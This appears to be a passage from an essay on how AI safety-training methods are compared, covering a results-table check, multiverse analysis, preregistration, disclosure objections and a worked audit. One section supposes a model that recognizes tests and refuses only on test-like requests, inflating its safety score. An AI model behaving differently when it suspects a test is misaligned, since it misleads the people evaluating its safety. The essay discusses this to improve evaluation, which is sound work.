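Cai and colleagues compare CAST with training all the heads, a random quarter of them, or the quarter with the most conflict. Their results table shows a safer alternative to CAST on all three starting models, although they write that CAST "dominates the frontier across all models", the easiest claim to check. On Llama, training the random quarter scores 94.4 for safety and CAST scores 92.6. On Qwen and Mistral, training all the heads is safer than CAST by 7.2 and 7.9 points. CAST preserves more general ability than these alternatives, so it wins at moderate safety weights.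 The alternatives overtake it at safety weights of 0.66 on Llama, 0.77 on Qwen and 0.45 on Mistral.

The shared learning rate may also have hurt one competing method. Training all of Llama's heads cut its score on school mathematics from 87.4 to 20.8, which suggests that the rate was too high for that method. The study averaged three seeds, which makes the results at that rate more precise but doesn't show how the method would have performed at a lower one.

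### Multiverse analysis

A multiverse analysis repeats a study's analysis under every defensible combination of choices and reports all the results. Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues proposed it for psychology in 2016 because researchers there could often process the same data in many reasonable ways but usually published the results from only one.

As a small example, the CAST paper gives scores on three safety tests and four tests of general ability. Pairing each safety test with each ability test, and ranking the four trained versions once by the plain average and once by the F1-style score, gives 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 analyses per starting model. The table counts how often each version comes first.

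| Starting model | CAST | All heads | Random quarter | Most-conflict quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 20 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen | 13 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Mistral | 8 | 6 | 5 | 5 |

CAST wins 41 of the 72 analyses, more than any other method, but the result is much firmer on Llama than on Mistral. The paper's averages over all the tests don't show this difference, because CAST has the best average F1-style score on all three models.

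These counts aren't probabilities, because the analyses share data and some deserve less weight than others. Mistral gets only 4 to 8% on the harder mathematics test, so rankings there depend on tiny differences. A researcher could reasonably drop that test, ideally before seeing which method does best on it. This multiverse also keeps the published models fixed. A full one would pick each method's model again under each rule, which requires the scores of every run.

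Fairness research shows why the choice of metric needs this kind of check. In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024) applied multiverse analysis to an algorithmic decision system and found that the same model could get very different fairness scores depending on how it was evaluated. In *Fairness Hacking*, Meding and Hagendorff (2024) describe two ways to exploit this freedom. One is to add or remove sensitive attributes, such as age or sex, until a chosen metric looks good. The other is to search through the metrics for one that makes the system look fair. They consider defences against the second to be at an early stage.

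Choosing between an F1-style score and a safety floor after seeing the results is very close to searching through metrics. The fairness work shows that researchers can do this, but not how often safety researchers do. Many probably use an F1-style score simply because earlier papers did.

### Preregistration

Preregistration means publishing a dated plan before collecting or seeing the results. For a comparison of training methods, the plan would list the search ranges, the number of runs, the selection rule, the validation and test prompts, and the main comparison. Researchers can still change the plan or explore other questions, as long as they say so.

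A preregistered plan prevents researchers from choosing the selection rule after seeing the winner, but it doesn't make the rule a good one. Someone could preregister refusal rate as the score, with no measure of over-refusal, and still follow the plan. The plan's date also can't prove that nobody had looked at earlier runs, which matters in machine learning because a pilot experiment may take 20 minutes.

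The two practices work best together. Researchers commit to one main result in the plan, and the multiverse shows how much that result depends on the plan's choices. Listing the multiverse's choices in the plan also stops researchers from adding favourable ones later.

### Objections to disclosure

The strongest practical objection is cost. A lab that can afford only one training run of a large model can't publish a frontier, so requiring one would restrict this research to the richest companies. But the minimum version mostly requires labs to describe runs they have already done. A lab with one run can report that it did only one, which setting it used and why. It can also sweep settings on a smaller model to find sensible ranges, though what works best there may not work best on the large model. The consistency training results, for example, changed from one starting model to the next.

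Companies may also refuse to publish their runs because the settings reveal how they train their products. They could release the two scores for each run without the settings, which is enough to draw a frontier and find the swap points. An outside auditor could check the rest in confidence. Some companies will still decline, since even the number of runs reveals something about their methods. Their claim that one method beats another is then weaker evidence than it would be with the runs attached.

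A third worry is that reporting more numbers gives people more chances to quote selectively. If a paper reports results under three rules, a company can quote only the one under which its method wins. This will sometimes happen, and naming one main result in advance only partly limits it. But selective quoting is also possible when a paper reports a single score, and then nobody can correct it. Readers can check the claim that CAST dominates its rivals only because Cai and colleagues published both scores for each method.

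### What reporting cannot fix

Complete reporting doesn't help if the tests measure the wrong thing. One threat is that a model may recognize when it is being tested.

A model may suspect that it is being tested without behaving better as a result. But if a training method teaches a model to refuse only when a request looks like a test item, the model's safety score would rise and its helpfulness score might not change. The method could then dominate its rivals under every rule for picking a model, even with fresh prompts and many seeds, and still produce a model that is less safe in use. Detecting this takes other evidence, such as tests that closely resemble real use or studies of how a model behaves when it does and doesn't suspect a test.

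Automatic judges can also mislabel responses. In one balanced sample, the judge that Zbib and colleagues used labeled 16.7% of responses to harmless prompts and 82.0% of responses to harmful ones as refusals. Human labels gave 23.3% and 76.7%, so the judge made the models look better on both scores. Every selection rule would use the same faulty labels. Releasing the responses would let others judge them again, but may be unwise when they contain harmful instructions.

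Results may also not carry over to other kinds of prompt. The five models that Zbib and colleagues picked refused 90 to 93% of harmful prompts in the main test. When users wrote Arabic in Latin letters, their refusal rates ranged from 34.8% to 88.6%. Better reporting of the main test couldn't have revealed this spread, which the researchers found by running another test.

### A worked audit

Suppose a paper claims that its new method, K, gives "the best balance of safety and helpfulness". The paper reports the best run of each method on 200 attacks and 100 harmless requests.

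| Method | Runs | Safety | Helpfulness | F1-style score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K (new) | 40 | 91 | 84 | 87.4 |
| L | 5 | 94 | 79 | 85.8 |
| M | 5 | 86 | 85 | 85.5 |

The paper doesn't define "best", but the last column suggests an F1-style score. The paper also doesn't describe a validation set, so the researchers probably used the same prompts to pick the model and report its results.

K also had 40 runs, while its rivals had five each. The standard error of K's F1-style score is about 2.2 points. If all the runs were equally good and their errors independent, the best of 40 would beat the best of five by about one standard error on average. But the runs share the same prompts, so their errors may be correlated, and a correlation of 0.5 would reduce the expected lead to about 1.5 points. K's actual lead over L, before rounding, is 1.5 points, so luck and extra runs could account for all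 of it.

The winner also depends on the selection rule. Only L meets a safety floor of 93, but if the floor is 85, M wins by one point of helpfulness. Under a weighted score, L overtakes K when the safety weight reaches 5/(5 + 3), or about 0.63. Each method wins under some reasonable rule, and the paper gives no reason to prefer the one that K wins.

The table has no row for the untrained model. If that model scored 60 for safety and 97 for helpfulness, it would rank first at safety weights up to about 0.30, and M would not rank first at any weight.

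These figures show that K's selected run had the highest F1-style score, although L's was safer and M's was slightly more helpful, but they don't show that K is the best method. To find out whether it is, the researchers could publish the scores of the other 47 runs, give L and M 35 more runs each, and test the newly selected runs on new prompts.
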